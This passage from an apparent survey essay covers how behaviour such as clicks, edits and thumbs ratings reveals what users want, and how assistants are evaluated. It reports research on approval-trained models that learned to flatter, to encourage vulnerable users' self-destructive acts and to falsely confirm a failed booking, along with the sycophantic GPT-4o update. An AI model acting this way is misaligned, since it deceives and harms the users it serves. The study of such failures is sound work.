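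*CommSketch* shows that a model can accept a sketch and still misunderstand it. In interviews for *Frontend Diffusion* (2025), a study of a tool that generates web pages, participants wanted the AI to ask when it was unsure instead of making assumptions. Asking would also help with training because, as Kim and colleagues point out, a response to an elicitive interface comes with the task, the current page, the decision being made and the alternatives offered. If the applicant sees a narrow column and a wide one and clicks the narrow one, the log already contains a pairwise comparison.

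## When behaviour shows what a person wants

A click on a narrow column instead of a wide one is good evidence of what the applicant wants, because the log records both columns. Most behaviour comes with no record of the alternatives. If the applicant leaves a sentence alone, a developer has to guess what else the applicant considered doing, and a wrong guess can lead the developer to misread the behaviour.

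### What the inference assumes

To conclude from someone's behaviour that they prefer one output to another, a developer relies on four premises.

| Premise | It holds if | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| The person had other options | The assistant offers two drafts | The assistant offers one draft and applications close in five minutes |
| They knew about them | The applicant reads both drafts | The second draft is off screen and the applicant never scrolls down |
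| They chose by preference | They pick the draft they would rather send | They click the first draft by accident or out of habit |
| The developer knows which options they had | The log contains both drafts | The log contains only the draft the applicant copied |

When the applicant clicks on one of two drafts, the log records both options the page offered. But the applicant may not have read both drafts, or may have favoured the first because it came first, as people do with search results.

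An applicant who leaves a sentence unchanged doesn't necessarily want it that way. They may have no time to revise, may not know that the assistant can change its tone, or may be too tired to care, and the log doesn't show whether they read the sentence at all.

An edit is stronger evidence that a writer prefers the new sentence to the old one, because people seldom rewrite a sentence by accident and the writer could have kept the original with no effort. But it gives much less evidence about whether they prefer the new sentence to others they hadn't thought of.

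### Reward-rational choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, turned this reasoning into a formula. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody presented the options to the person. The probability of a behaviour rises with its reward compared with the alternatives:

P(c) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / the sum of exp(β × r(ψ(c′))) over every option c′ in C

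- **c** is what the person did, and **C** is the set of things they could have done, including c.
- **r** is the reward, a score for how much the person wants an output.
- **ψ**, the grounding function, translates each option into an output that r can score. A click on a draft stands for that draft. A request such as "make it warmer" stands for all the letters that would satisfy it, and the formula then uses their average reward.
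- **β** is the rationality coefficient, which sets how closely people's choices follow the reward. At 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they pick the best option almost every time.

If the applicant's rewards for the two drafts are 2 and 1, the probability that they pick the first draft is 50% when β is 0, 73% when β is 1 and 95% when β is 3. With two options and a β of 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula that most reward models use.

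The prediction depends only on β multiplied by r, so a researcher can't tell from one person's clicks whether that person has strong tastes and chooses carelessly or has weak tastes and chooses carefully.

Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from the older idea that people settle for options that are good enough. They assume that people therefore fall short of the best available reward by a certain amount on average. Many patterns of choice would fit that description, and the formula gives the one that makes no further assumptions. A larger average shortfall means a smaller β.

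Kinds of feedback differ in their set of options and in how each option becomes an output.

| Feedback | What the applicant does | Assumed options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Clicks the first draft | The two drafts | That draft |
| Correction | Rewrites a sentence | Every change they could have made | The whole letter after the change |
| Demonstration | Writes a letter without help | Every letter they could have written | That letter |
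| Stopping | Halts the assistant halfway | Stopping it or letting it finish | The half-written letter or the finished one |
| Thumbs down | Presses the button | Thumbs up or thumbs down | Up stands for the letter they got, down for the letter they expected |

The last row reflects research, cited by Jeon and colleagues, showing that people reward and punish a system based on how well it did compared with their expectations. A thumbs-down on a decent letter may therefore come from someone who expected an excellent one.

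Corrections need the most interpretation. When a person pushes a robot's arm at one point in its movement, Jeon and colleagues spread the change smoothly along the rest of the path, assuming the person wanted more than a sudden detour. A developer also has to interpret corrections to text. If the applicant changes "utilise" to "use" in the opening sentence, they may want plainer wording throughout or may only dislike that word.

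Jeon and colleagues also point out that people's choice of which kind of feedback to give is informative. An applicant who could have edited a draft but closed the window probably thought it was beyond repair, unless they were already satisfied with it.

### When the developer assumes the wrong alternatives

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye. They never notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

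The same thing could happen with cover letters. Suppose an applicant sees two drafts, with rewards of 1 and 0, and doesn't notice a "More" button that leads to a third with a reward of 3. With a β of 1, they pick the first draft 73% of the time. If a developer assumes they saw all three, the true rewards imply they would pick the first only 11% of the time. Each click on the first draft then looks like evidence that the applicant dislikes the third, even though they would have liked it most.

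Freedman and colleagues used simulated people and robots on 20 × 20 grids to measure the damage when a robot is wrong about which routes a person can take. The person wanted to avoid squares with lava but also to keep the route short. The robot watched the person take the best available route and inferred how much they minded lava and distance. The researchers then compared how well the robot did when it assumed the wrong set of available routes and when it knew the right one.

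The median loss was zero for each type of error tested, because the error usually didn't change how the robot ended up behaving. The serious failures came when the person couldn't take the best route but the robot's list of the person's options included it. If the list also included everything the person could do, the average loss was 0.23. If it left out some of the person's real options, the average was 2.06 and the worst case was 24.7.

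In an extreme case, an assistant offers the applicant a three-page letter and a two-page letter, and they reluctantly take the shorter one. The three-page letter is missing from the developer's records, and the developer wrongly assumes that one-page and half-page letters were also offered. The applicant then seems to have picked the longest letter available, so the developer concludes that the applicant likes long letters when they actually prefer short ones.

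Freedman and colleagues suggest that when in doubt, it may be safer to assume too many options than too few. That would prevent this reversal, but not the mistake about the peanuts. They chose most of the option sets at random, so the size of the losses doesn't indicate how often such errors would occur with real users.

### How far one behaviour should move a belief

Bayes' rule shows how much a developer should learn from a behaviour. The developer divides the probability of the behaviour if a hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false, then multiplies the prior odds of the hypothesis by the result.

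Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance (odds of 1 to 1) that the applicant prefers plain wording to formal wording. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Behaviour | Chance if they prefer plain | Chance if they prefer formal | Ratio | New belief that they prefer plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spends a long time on the plain draft | 40% | 36% | 1.1 | 53% |
| Replaces a formal sentence with a plain one and keeps the change | 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% |
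| Makes no such change | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 42% |

Long reading is only weak evidence that someone prefers plain wording, because a person who prefers formal wording might also linger on the plain draft, perhaps because a blunt sentence confused them. Whether long reading counts for or against a preference can even depend on how a developer measures reading time, as IFLLM and the laboratory eye-tracking study showed. The edit is much stronger evidence, because few people who like formal wording would make it and keep it. It would take 17 independent long readings to provide as much evidence.

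The last row shows that not editing is also evidence, but only if the applicant read the formal sentence and had time to change it. Otherwise, the absence of an edit is about equally likely whatever the applicant wanted, so the belief should stay near 50%.

A developer could estimate the real probabilities by counting how often each behaviour accompanies users' explicit choices.

### Counting the same evidence twice

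With several behaviours, a developer can multiply the ratios. Combining the long reading with the edit gives a ratio of about 6.7 and a belief of 87%. Jeon and colleagues note that this is valid only if the behaviours are independent given the reward. In the example, among people who prefer plain wording, slow readers must be as likely to make the edit as everyone else, and the same must be true among people who prefer formal wording.

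Measurements of reading often fail this test. If a confusing sentence stops the applicant for 20 seconds, the log will show a long reading time, slow scrolling, a still pointer and a fixed gaze. If a developer turned that pause into ten measurements, each with a ratio of about 1.1, and multiplied the ratios, the belief would rise from 50% to 74%. The correct figure is about 53%, because there was only one pause.

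Counting repeated actions separately causes bigger errors when the signal is stronger. If the applicant uses find-and-replace to change "utilise" to "use" in ten places, they have made one decision about one word, but counting ten separate edits, each with a ratio of 6, would give odds of more than 60 million to one.

A developer can avoid this by counting behaviours with a common cause as one piece of evidence, or by training a model on all the measurements together so that it learns how they overlap, as IFLLM does with a random forest.

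### Learning from several kinds of feedback

Combining signals is most useful when they fail in different ways. *MAVRL* (2026) illustrates this in a simulated grid where a program had to infer how good each square was. Demonstrations clearly showed what was good along the expert's route but little about the rest of the grid. Pairwise comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes overrated squares that people merely passed through often. Ratings identified the goal but little else, and stopping the program showed which areas were bad but not where to go. A model trained on all four signals closely recovered the true rewards.

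The best signal to ask for can also change as a system learns. Jeon and colleagues tested this with a simulated person who never made a mistake. They used eight grids, four for learning and four for testing, with ten requests for feedback in each run. Demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards quickly and then added little, while comparisons were slower but eventually more precise. A program that could ask for either did better than one limited to demonstrations, and it needed fewer requests than one limited to comparisons.

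*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, at the limit of what each type of data can reveal, comparisons leave less doubt about the reward than demonstrations or corrections do. Comparisons can set any two behaviours against each other, while a demonstration or correction involves only behaviours with the same starting point. This result does not rule out the early advantage of demonstrations, and a developer with time for just a few questions may still learn more from a demonstration.

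In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six types of simulated feedback in ten environments, mostly walking robots and driving. They trained a separate reward model on 10,000 examples of each type. Descriptions, which score a whole group of similar actions at once, generally worked best, but demonstrations worked best in an environment with a swimming robot. The simulated descriptions used each group's average reward, calculated from the true scores. A person couldn't do this calculation, so real people's descriptions might work less well.

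People also vary in how carefully they give different kinds of feedback. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) used both simulations and a study with real people. Estimating β from data for each type of feedback led to better reward models than using one default value, and overestimating people's rationality could do serious harm. When people performed a task very badly, comparisons became more informative than demonstrations. For example, an applicant who writes poorly may still recognise the better of two letters.

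### When people do what they don't want

A developer who gets the options and probabilities right could still misread behaviour, because people sometimes choose things they wish they hadn't. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from people's choices, from stated preferences, which people report.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. It would be fine for the host to refill a bowl of salad, but refilling the crisps may make things worse, since the guest may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

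Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. System 2 thinks ahead and decides whether to start a session and, when system 1 isn't engaged, whether to leave. The researchers count only system 2's preferences as what the person really wants.

This example uses their model with invented numbers. Suppose an assistant has an average of ten useful messages for the applicant, each worth 1.5 units, and reading any message takes time worth 1 unit, so the useful messages bring an average net benefit of 5 units. Each message ends with a tempting offer, such as "Want to know the one phrase recruiters hate?" Let p be the chance that the offer makes the applicant read on automatically. After the useful messages run out, the applicant reads an average of p/(1 − p) more messages.

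| Version | Useful messages | Wasted messages | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with p at 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| More tempting, with p at 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| More useful, with p at 0.5 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |

Both changes lengthen the session from 11 messages to 14, so a developer who measured only session length would consider them equally successful, but one cuts the applicant's benefit by three quarters and the other increases it. If p rises above 5/6, the waste outweighs the benefit, and an applicant who thinks ahead stops using the assistant. The developer would see sessions get steadily longer until the user suddenly left.

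Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to make its users happy, so the harm comes from misreading their behaviour, not from greed. Their model shows that such harm is possible, but not how common it is.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence from Twitter. The platform ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten newest posts from accounts that user followed. Users then said whether they wanted to see posts like each one, without knowing which list it came from.

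Overall, users liked the algorithm's posts slightly more than those in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political posts less, by 0.18 standard deviations, and these posts expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to which political posts people said they wanted to see, but the small overall difference gives no reason to think that engagement generally favours posts people like less.

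### Whether preferences are the right target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises the more fundamental objection that even an accurate record of someone's preferences would be the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant.

The formula behind reward-rational choice treats human error as random noise, but people make systematic errors, such as fearing losses too much or judging an option by how it is described. Developers can't learn both these errors and people's preferences from behaviour alone. If β, the formula's rationality parameter, and every reward changed sign, the formula would make exactly the same predictions. A person who always pursues what they want would therefore look the same as one who always pursues what they don't want, and developers need an assumption from outside the data to rule out the second description.

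Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, some of which they can't weigh on a single scale. An applicant might want a letter to be both honest and impressive but have no fixed rate for trading one for the other. A reward model still gives each letter a single score. In their survey of feedback types, Metz and colleagues concede that a true reward function may not exist when people judge outputs by subjective and inconsistent standards.

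Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that AI systems follow standards that suit their role and that the people affected would negotiate. A good careers adviser, for example, wouldn't invent a qualification, even for a client who would happily accept it. But such standards don't determine whether this applicant's letter should be warm or brisk, so an assistant following them would still need evidence of what the applicant likes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reward learning can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to make trade-offs.

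*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that if an assistant's only goal is to satisfy the preferences people express, nothing distinguishes serving users from changing what they want. For example, an applicant who has read 50 effusive drafts may start to prefer effusive letters.

### The case for using behaviour anyway

Stated preferences have biases of their own. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly 20 posts by what the user said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but mainly by removing posts by the user's political opponents and posts attacking the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The analysis was exploratory and had few posts to choose from, but it suggests that asking people what they want could also reinforce their existing views. Annotators' ratings are biased too, for instance towards confident wording.

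Behavioural data is also far more plentiful than stated preferences, which Milli and colleagues say platforms rarely observe. Almost everyone who uses an assistant leaves some behavioural trace.

Users also have more at stake than annotators, which should make them choose more carefully. But higher stakes don't help them notice an error they can't check, and hardly affect pauses and scrolling, which take almost no effort.

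A developer can combine behavioural signals with explicit choices, as IFLLM did when it used explicit choices to interpret reading behaviour. This works best while the assistant stays much the same. Training the assistant to elicit this behaviour from users changes the assistant, and the behaviour may then no longer reflect people's preferences in the same way.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

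OpenAI ran into this problem when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to please a user at the expense of honest or useful answers.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

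The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards OpenAI already used in training. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a test of each change's effect, so thumbs data probably contributed to the sycophancy but may not have caused it alone.

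Users' reactions also helped the update pass its checks. OpenAI tested the new model with a small group of users, compared versions on measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, and got good results. If thumbs ratings reward flattery, a test that relies on them will also favour a flattering model. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when user tests look positive.

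OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Kleinberg and colleagues draw a similar distinction between what tempts people now and what they are glad of later.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a social chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, gives more detail on how thumbs ratings mislead. In a small study, models that predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation largely agreed with a reward model trained on annotators' preferences. But the team found them unsuitable as direct rewards for several reasons:

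- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and waited for the final answer, so the model learned to favour long answers over questions.
- They often gave a thumbs-up as they said goodbye, when compliments are common, so it learned to favour flattery.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, had a different ratio of positive to negative reactions from others, so it could predict a reaction from the topic alone.
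- It gave too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed before the answer.

The team now uses these predictions only to help choose among several answers written by its models, and trains later versions to imitate the chosen ones. It also watches for signs that training has gone too far. On users' conversations, its reward model scored the twelfth version's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, yet engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team has since tried to keep this win rate below 65%. This guards against errors in the reward model, but the team still measures success by engagement, so it doesn't protect users when their interests and engagement diverge.

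### Training on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what could happen if a developer repeatedly trained a model on users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave positive or negative ratings. After each round, the team trained the model on those ratings with KTO and collected new conversations.

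Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to encourage simulated users who asked for support in something self-destructive, such as taking drugs again, because they rewarded encouragement. In another test, the booking tool returned an error when the model tried to book a flight. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Composer's developers saw a milder version of this when their model learned to avoid penalties without helping the user.

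A model can learn harmful behaviour even when few users reward it. In the tests where users asked for emotional support, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of them reward harmful encouragement and described those users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and encouraged only them, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't call the 2% gullible. The researchers point out that paid annotators are safer in this respect, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it and can't adapt to that person's weaknesses.

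Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change, and missed it completely when only 2% of users were vulnerable. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The 2% result is worth taking seriously even if real users don't behave like the simulated ones, but the study can't show how quickly the effect would appear in a real product. The team trained small models that are now old and chose situations in which they expected problems, but they found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF taught a model to mislead real people judging its answers to factual and coding questions.

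The remedies they tried worked only partly. Adding conventional safety data had little effect, even at 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some cases. In the booking test, it stopped the model from lying, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect than a false confirmation. For example, it questioned whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

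The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that most proposals for training models not to manipulate people have had mixed success or require cumbersome testing. Rewarding true statements can teach a model to deceive more subtly. Rewarding users' wellbeing requires a developer to weigh what people want now against what they say they want after reflection. Waiting for users to reflect would help with flattery they later regret, but not with the false booking confirmation, which they may not discover until they reach the airport.

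## How the choice of signal changes evaluation

Developers also need signals to decide whether a new model is better than the old one. An applicant might vote for one assistant's draft, finish sooner with a second and get more replies from employers with a third, so the best assistant depends on what the developer measures.

### Outputs, interactions and results

| What the developer judges | Question about the cover letter | Usual measures |
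|---|---|---|
| The output | Is this a good letter? | Benchmark scores, votes, annotators' ratings |
| The interaction | How hard was it to get this letter? | Task time, number of requests, workload questionnaires, observation, interviews |
| The result for the person | Did the letter help the applicant? | Success at the task, follow-up surveys, later events such as an employer's reply |

NLP researchers mostly judge outputs, either with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks and scoring rules, or by asking people to vote between two answers. HCI researchers more often judge interactions by timing people, watching them work and interviewing them afterwards. Many also use a workload questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index, in which people rate a task's mental and physical demands, time pressure, effort and frustration, and how well they think they did.

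When a job applicant uses an assistant to write an application letter, a ten-minute session could mean that the assistant quickly wrote a good letter or that the applicant gave up. Observing the session would show which happened, and an interview might reveal why. Neither would show whether the letter impressed an employer, and even a rejection might only mean that another applicant had more experience.

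### HALIE

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to compare these kinds of evidence. Its framework, HALIE, sorts measures by whether they assess the final output or the process, whether they take an outsider's view or the user's, and whether they concern quality or preference (such as enjoyment). This gives eight kinds of measure, and ordinary benchmarks cover only one, an outsider's judgement of the output's quality.

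The team collected 1,015 logs of people using four models for social chat, quiz questions, crosswords, summaries and metaphors. The models, all now obsolete, were three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Jumbo, from AI21 Labs.

TextDavinci, a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions, did best with users on most measures. People who consulted it in the quiz got 69% of questions right, against 48–54% with the other models. TextBabbage, a much smaller model, was the least accurate on nutrition questions by itself but tied for best when people used it. Each topic had only six questions, so a few reversals like this could be chance.

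Ratings and performance conflicted more clearly in the crosswords. Users rated TextDavinci the most helpful model for all five puzzles, but its users got significantly more letters right in only one puzzle and did significantly worse in another. Lee and colleagues suspect that its errors seemed helpful because they were fluent and confident.

For summaries, outside judges checked whether everything in the model's summary followed from the original document, and users edited the summaries until they were satisfied. The last column shows the average number of words changed divided by the average length of the model's summary.

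| Model | Consistent with the document | Words users changed | Changes per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 65% | 12.4 | 0.70 |
| TextBabbage | 89% | 16.3 | 0.81 |
| Davinci | 57% | 14.2 | 0.84 |
| Jumbo | 56% | 15.1 | 1.03 |

The outside judges found TextBabbage by far the most consistent, perhaps because it copied long passages from the document. Users changed more words in its summaries than in any other model's, but its summaries were also the longest. Adjusting for length moves it from last place to second, so the ranking depends on both whose judgement researchers use and how they count edits.

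### Benchmark scores and real users

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) has since tested more directly whether a benchmark score predicts how well people do with a model. People answered 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a widely used benchmark, with the help of a chatbot. When the models answered alone, GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. With users, the gap shrank to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot and 5 when they tried the question themselves first.

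The benchmark therefore ranked the two models correctly but exaggerated the difference. It also predicted accuracy with users poorly on individual questions, where the correlation between a model's accuracy alone and with users was about 0.45. Users sometimes left out part of a question, which lowered both models' accuracy, but they also caught some mistakes, and Llama made more of them.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed answers from 667 of these people, who got 55.5% of questions right unaided. Llama scored only 39% alone but raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16 percentage points, while GPT-4o scored 71% alone and raised it by an estimated 24. The margins of error for the two gains overlap, so it is uncertain which model helped people more.

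At least 38% of the variation in people's skill at working with AI also could not be predicted from their skill at answering questions. If users choose their own model, a developer could mistake differences in how well users work with AI for differences between models, which is a reason to assign models at random.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap between models and their users. They gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web search or their own knowledge. Given the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 95% of the time on average. People using the models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was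 worse than the control group.

The loss occurred both before and after the model gave its advice. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, often because people had not mentioned all their symptoms. People then left many of the correct suggestions out of their answers. Command R+ performed worst on its own but mentioned relevant conditions most often in conversations with users, though the differences between models in those conversations were within the margin of error.

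The comparison group helps explain why AI helped in one study and not in the other. The *ChatBench* participants were meant to have no other help, while the medical control group could search the web. The medical participants also had to decide which symptoms to describe, whereas the *ChatBench* participants had a complete question with four possible answers.

Simulated users are cheaper than real ones, but they did not reproduce these problems when Bean and colleagues had language models play the patients. The results were better than those with real people and only weakly related to them. Training a simulator on some of the real conversations in *ChatBench* raised the correlation between its results and those of real users on new questions by more than 20 points.

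The models in these experiments are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. In *Kolab*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) studied more recent systems by recording the screens of 50 professionals as they did their own work with Claude and other AI tools. Of the AI outputs they acted on, the professionals used 66% unchanged, modified 19% and rejected 15%. Much of this happened outside the chat window, where a chat log would not record it. For instance, an architect rebuilt Claude's floor plan in a design program and corrected the circulation around the lobby.

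The team also asked models to predict the professionals' satisfaction from the recorded work. GPT-6's predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the real ratings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's had a correlation of 0.08. The professionals gave 55% of sessions the top score, so a model that always predicted that score would be right more than half the time but would never identify a bad session. *RealCLI* (2026), a benchmark for command-line agents, also found that agents with similar task success could differ in how well they collaborated.

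### Voting arenas

On Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a public voting site, visitors choose the better of two anonymous models' answers or declare a tie. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. Visitors write their own requests but may have no use for the answers beyond voting on them.

Small differences in rank mean little. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology news site, put Claude Fable 5 first in early September with 1507 points and gave every model in the top ten at least 1492. On this scale, a lead of 15 points means winning about 52% of comparisons.

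The type of task can matter more. In the same week, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max was 22nd in the general ranking, while a newer version entered the ranking for web interface code in fourth place. The version change may explain some of the difference. In October, Arena added a ranking of model behaviour that covers unrequested actions, misattributed statements and false claims to have finished a task. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary results and Claude Fable was ninth. People may like a model's answers without being able to see how it behaves as an agent.

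*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the best-known criticism of Chatbot Arena, found that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each had a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Several of the critics work at Cohere, which enters its own models in Chatbot Arena.

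LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this bias disappears quickly as new votes arrive. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions of a model in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. It also promised to mark retired models, after the critics counted 205 that had disappeared from the site, compared with 47 on the official list. It disputed other claims in *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

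Collecting new votes corrects for luck, but not for a model version that suits the voters without being more useful. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes the operator's statement that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised "to optimize for human preference". The operator changed its rules afterwards. Surge AI argues that voters skim answers and reward length and heavy formatting, but it sells human feedback, so it has a commercial interest in the criticism. Arena has a commercial interest too. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service brings in $100 million a year from customers that include AI developers.

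### An arena inside a code editor

Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *Copilot Arena*, a free code editor extension that shows programmers completions from two models, one above the other. When a programmer accepts one by pressing a key, the system counts this implicit feedback as a vote.

Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models, about one vote for every 390 suggestions the system served. The ranking from these votes correlated at 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking and 0.48 with its general one, but between −0.15 and 0.10 with three coding benchmarks. This fits the idea that votes measure something that benchmarks don't. The evidence is weak, though, because with only ten models, a correlation of 0.62 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 0.9.

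To remove some biases, the system randomises which completion is on top and waits for both before showing either, so a fast model can't win by appearing first. But programmers care about speed, and this ranking doesn't account for it. Slow pairs also received fewer votes.

A vote records which completion a programmer accepted, but not whether they kept it. Chi and colleagues did not measure how long accepted code survives, which they left to future work. Measuring survival could change the ranking, since the first-year students described earlier immediately changed or deleted more than half of the suggestions they accepted.

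### What a text benchmark can represent

An assistant that works with someone for months should remember what they like. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RealPref, a benchmark that tests whether assistants do this, using 100 invented users and 1,300 preferences. Each test hides clues to a preference in a long conversation history, then asks for advice that the preference should affect. The clues take four forms, shown here with the cover letter.

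| Form | What the applicant might write |
|---|---|
| Direct statement | "I prefer plain wording." |
| Mention during another discussion | "My website needs a new page. I like plain wording, so keep it simple." |
| Hint through style | "Who talks like that? I drive a forklift." |
| Experience over several conversations | First "Let's try a formal letter", later "I felt silly sending it", and finally "The simple one felt right" |

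A language model graded the advice. Scores fell as the clues became less direct and as the history grew from about 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. They fell further when the unrelated conversations came after the clue, even at the same total length. A one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences helped.

The question format also affected the results. Without seeing any history, a model answered 56% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The right answer can stand out from the other options. For example, if someone dislikes routine exercise, three options may describe routines and only one something spontaneous. On true-or-false versions, the same model scored 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

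RealPref can represent anything a user would type, including complaints and accounts of what happened after they followed advice. It has no thumbs ratings or changing preferences, which Guo and colleagues list as future work along with images and real users. It also has no edits, pauses or pointer movements. A benchmark could include the sentence before and after an edit, or a note that the user paused for 20 seconds. But someone would have to decide which events to write down, and a model given "the user hesitated" would be using that person's interpretation.

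One of the three scoring scales rewards answers that mention the user's preference, which adds the assumption that users want to see it mentioned. An assistant that writes a plain letter without comment may score lower than one that says, "Since you prefer plain wording…", even though real users might find the remark tiresome.

### Circular evaluation

Evaluation is circular when developers judge a model by the same signal they trained it to increase. Suppose an assistant suggests sentences to applicants. They accept 40% of accurate sentences and 60% of sentences that exaggerate their experience, because the exaggerations sound impressive and the applicants don't check them. The developer then trains a new version to raise acceptance, and it learns to exaggerate more often.

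| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate sentences suggested | 900 | 600 |
| Exaggerated sentences suggested | 100 | 400 |
| Accurate sentences accepted | 360 | 240 |
| Exaggerated sentences accepted | 60 | 240 |
| Acceptance rate | 42% | 48% |
| Exaggerated share of accepted sentences | 14% | 50% |

Acceptance rises by six points, but the applicants get fewer accurate sentences and four times as many exaggerated ones. A thumbs-up button would probably not reveal the problem, since people who accept an impressive sentence are likely to approve of it too. OpenAI's user tests did not stop the sycophantic GPT-4o update for a similar reason. In its product experiments, Cursor judged Composer partly by the same kinds of reactions it had been trained on.

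A developer can avoid this by keeping a different kind of signal out of training and using it for evaluation. A week later, they could ask 100 applicants from each group to check the accepted sentence against their work history. On average, they would find 14 exaggerations from the old version and 50 from the new one. Interviews with a few applicants could reveal problems the developer hadn't thought to count.

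Later events are harder to use because many other things affect them. If 10% of letters written with the old version get a reply and the new version lowers that to 8%, the developer needs about 3,200 letters from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A held-out signal also loses its value if the developer keeps choosing whichever version scores best on it, because this favours versions that happen to suit that signal.

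Circularity can also come from the choice of test data. Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark drawn from arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model had become better at arena-style requests, but not necessarily at anything else. Access to arena data was also uneven. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 30%.

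### People missing from the logs

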